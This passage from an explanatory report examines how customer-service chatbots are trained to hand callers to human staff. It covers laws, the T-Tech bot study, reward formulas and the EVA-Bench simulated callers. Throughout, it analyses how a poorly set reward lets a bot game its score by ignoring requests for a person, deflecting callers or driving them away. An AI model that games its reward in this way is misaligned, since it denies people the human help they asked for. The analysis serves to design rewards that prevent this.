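Another Californian law, AB 578, requires food delivery platforms to offer a human representative when automated systems can't resolve a customer's problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline. On October 20, 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would require a single button or command for reaching a person. PYMNTS reports that businesses would also have to keep records of every automated interaction for three years, which would make ignored requests easier to find. Maine and Utah require companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with a bot, but these laws don't regulate access to a person.

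### A chat bot with handoff as a normal outcome

The referral-programme bot that Stoianov and colleagues built at the company T-Tech shows how training can include the request. The bot works in text chat, and each time it responds it does one of four things: answers, asks a clarifying question, hands the customer to an operator, or returns them to the company's general routing system if they have changed the subject. It should hand over when the customer explicitly asks for an operator, when the problem needs authority it doesn't have, or when a dispute remains unresolved, such as when the customer rejects its explanation. If the bot can find the answer, it shouldn't hand over just because the question is hard.

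In the randomised test described earlier, this bot closed more conversations without an operator than the older one did, and fewer customers came back. Customers asked for an operator about as often with either bot. If both bots honoured every request, requests accounted for about a third of the conversations that operators handled with the old bot (11.8 of 36.7 percentage points) and about 60% with the new one (11.7 of 19.2). Nearly all the drop in operator-handled conversations would then have come from conversations in which nobody had asked for an operator.

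The offline results are less reassuring. The automated judge rated the bot as meeting the customer's need in 71.5% of the 500 test conversations, compared with 80.4% for a version trained to imitate a stronger model's answers (supervised fine-tuning). The difference is about 45 conversations.

Ignored requests might explain some of it, but Stoianov and colleagues don't report them separately from the judge's other errors. The imitating version handed over 11.0% of the conversations and sent another 22.9% back to general routing. The deployed bot gave written answers in 88.9%, which leaves at most 11.1% for handoffs, rerouting and clarifying questions combined. Some of its extra answers may have gone to customers who wanted an operator, and others to customers who had changed the subject.

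The judge also makes mistakes. When human annotators checked a separate set of 270 responses, a majority agreed with only 65% of the errors the judge flagged, and the judge missed a quarter of the errors the annotators found. So ignored requests could account for much of the gap or almost none of it.

The reward leaves room for the problem. Leaving aside penalties for overlong or malformed output, a written answer earns

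(support × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage) + look-up bonus) × penalty factor

with the part in the outer brackets capped at 1. Support measures how well the evidence the bot retrieved backs up its claims. Coverage measures how much of the operator's verified information the answer includes, and it falls if the answer misses what the customer needs. The look-up bonus is worth up to 0.2.

A bot might ignore a customer's request for an operator but give a fully supported answer. If the judge treats ignoring the request as a complete miss, coverage is 0 and the penalty factor is 0.91. The answer still scores between 0.3 × 0.91 = 0.27 and 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.46, depending on the bonus.

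A handoff, by contrast, can receive no reward if the customer's latest message doesn't match the list of phrases described earlier. "I want somebody to look at this properly" might not match. The same problem could arise when a customer asks for an operator and then answers a routing question, because the request is no longer in the latest message. Unless the handoff qualifies on other grounds, the bot would score higher by ignoring the request. A company could fix this by having a model check the whole conversation for an unmet request.

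In a nine-day live trial, the deployed version did better than the imitating one, despite its lower offline score. It closed 84.4% of conversations without an operator, compared with 82.2%, and reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of its conversations, compared with 3.1%. For four weeks after the launch, the share of conversations closed without an operator stayed between 84% and 88%, but customer ratings averaged about 4.1 out of 5, down from 4.4 in the randomised test. The mix of customers may have changed, so the lower ratings don't show that the bot got worse.

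### Setting the reward

Instead of subtracting points for every handoff, a company could leave honoured requests unscored, subtract at least as many points for a hang-up as for a handoff, or reward solved problems whoever solves them. The table applies these rewards to the two callers from the earlier penalty example. As before, deflecting the habitual escalator once has a 40% chance of leading to a solution and a 25% chance of leading to a hang-up. For the failed caller, the chances are 5% and 45%. A problem the bot solves earns 1 point. In the last row, problems solved by staff also earn 1 point, and staff solve 85% of the problems they receive.

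| Reward | Failed caller: transfer / deflect | Habitual escalator: transfer / deflect |
|---|---|---|
| Honoured requests and hang-ups both score 0 | 0 / 0.05 | 0 / 0.40 |
| Handoffs and hang-ups each cost 1 | −1 / −0.90 | −1 / −0.20 |
| Solved problems earn 1, whoever solves them; handoffs cost 0.3 | 0.55 / 0.33 | 0.55 / 0.59 |

Scoring honoured requests at zero removes the penalty for handing over, but the bot still scores slightly higher by deflecting a caller it has failed to help, because it occasionally solves the problem and isn't penalised when the caller hangs up. A penalty of 0.12 for each hang-up would be enough to reverse this. Leaving calls with honoured requests out of training altogether would open the loophole described earlier, in which the bot annoys callers into asking for a person. Leaving out only the transfer, and scoring everything the bot did before it, would mostly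 close that loophole.

Penalizing hang-ups as heavily as handoffs removes most of the bot's incentive to drive callers away, but not all of it. Deflecting the caller the bot has failed still scores slightly better (−0.90 compared with −1), so the reward must penalize hang-ups more than handoffs, or penalize delay too.

Hang-ups are also ambiguous. Someone who hears their balance and hangs up has got what they wanted, and a bot that loses points for this might learn to keep callers on the line until they say goodbye. Hang-ups in the queue are hard to score for another reason. If they aren't penalized, the bot can send people into a 40-minute queue without losing points, but if they count in full, it loses points because the company has too few staff.

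Rewarding solved problems gives the best result in this example. The bot transfers the caller it has failed to help and offers help to the habitual escalator. If it can't tell them apart, and habitual escalators make 200 of every 290 requests as in the earlier example, it scores higher by transferring everyone (0.55 compared with 0.51). The small penalty for handoffs still favors solving the problems it can.

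It is hard to tell which problems were solved. Repeat contact takes days to measure, and the result depends on the period chosen. In the T-Tech test, the new bot's advantage was 3.7 percentage points after 24 hours, 5.2 after 48 hours and 2.9 after five days. Customers who give up for good never contact the company again, so a bot could score well by driving them to a competitor. Where possible, the company should check directly whether the problem was solved, for example by seeing whether the payment went through.

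An automated judge of helpfulness is quicker but can mislead. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their bot to follow templates based on operators' answers. A judge rated its answers above the deployed version's in 74% of comparisons, excluding ties. But the template-trained version closed fewer conversations without an operator (78.6% compared with 84.4%) and saved operators much less time.

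A reward for solved problems also makes the bot's score depend on what employees do after a transfer. In a week when many staff are new, the bot would earn less than usual for transferring the same calls. The company could reduce this effect by basing the reward for a transfer on how often staff usually solve that type of problem, instead of on the result of each call.

The company can also prevent the model from learning to refuse transfers by taking the decision out of training. Separate software detects a request and makes the transfer, or the single offer of help, regardless of what the trained model would have done. Horvitz and Paek used a similar arrangement in their simulations, adding their transfer rule on top of VoiceDialer without rebuilding it.

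But the rule works only if the software recognises the request. A list of phrases will miss indirect requests and may be triggered when a caller mentions a letting agent. A bot that processes audio directly may need a separate transcription system to detect requests. The model also still controls what the bot does before the request. If transfers under the rule lower its score, it can learn not to mention that staff are available, so the reward shouldn't penalise these transfers.

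The best of these arrangements is probably a fixed rule for explicit requests combined with a reward for solved problems. The rule protects callers who ask for a human, and the reward encourages the bot to transfer callers who are struggling but haven't asked. Staff should also regularly check calls where the transcript contains a request but the log shows no transfer.

PYMNTS reports that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This protects buyers from paying when the bot doesn't finish the job, but the vendor also earns more when its bot transfers fewer conversations to humans. A company that buys a bot on these terms should set the rule for transfers itself.

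### Training with simulated callers

A bot can't learn to handle requests for a human agent if it never receives them during training, even if the reward is well designed. Training often uses simulated callers, as in the SpeechGym experiment, and designers decide what those callers may say.

*EVA-Bench* shows how a simulation's instructions can suppress requests for a human agent. Bogavelli and colleagues wrote 213 scenarios covering an airline, a healthcare employer's HR department and a company's IT support. Each simulated caller is a language model with a goal, a personality and instructions about transfers. In some scenarios, these instructions forbid the caller to ask for a supervisor or live agent. Airline callers in those scenarios must also refuse any transfer the bot offers, even if the bot says it can't continue without one, and then end the call.

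This is reasonable in a benchmark. The software scores each call partly by comparing the company's simulated database with the exact result it should contain, and the instructions keep callers on a path with one correct result. But *EVA-Bench* is for testing bots, and training a bot only on callers like these would wrongly teach it to offer transfers less often. It would never hear anyone ask for a person, and every transfer it offered would lead to a refusal and a failed call.

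Other *EVA-Bench* scenarios allow or require a transfer, but the simulated caller says goodbye and hangs up as soon as the transfer begins. The bot gets no information about how long the caller would have waited or whether the employee could have helped, so a reward for solved problems would need that information from another source.

Simulated hang-ups are also unreliable. In a check of four systems, Bogavelli and colleagues had to rerun 12% of trials, almost always because the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions. In 64% of the 714 trials flagged for such straying, the caller hung up too early, for example by giving the bot a piece of information and ending the call before it could act. *EVA-Bench* filters out such calls before scoring. Without a similar filter, a bot in training would lose points for hang-ups it did not cause.

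To prepare a bot for real requests, designers would need simulated callers who ask for a human agent. Some should ask during the greeting, some after the second misunderstanding, and some because their problem needs an employee's authority. Some should accept an offer of help, and others should refuse it or hang up. The company can take these proportions from its own calls, ideally from a randomised test like the one described in the previous section. If 8% of real callers hang up when the bot offers help but only 2% of simulated ones do, the bot will learn to make offers that drive away more callers than they did in training.
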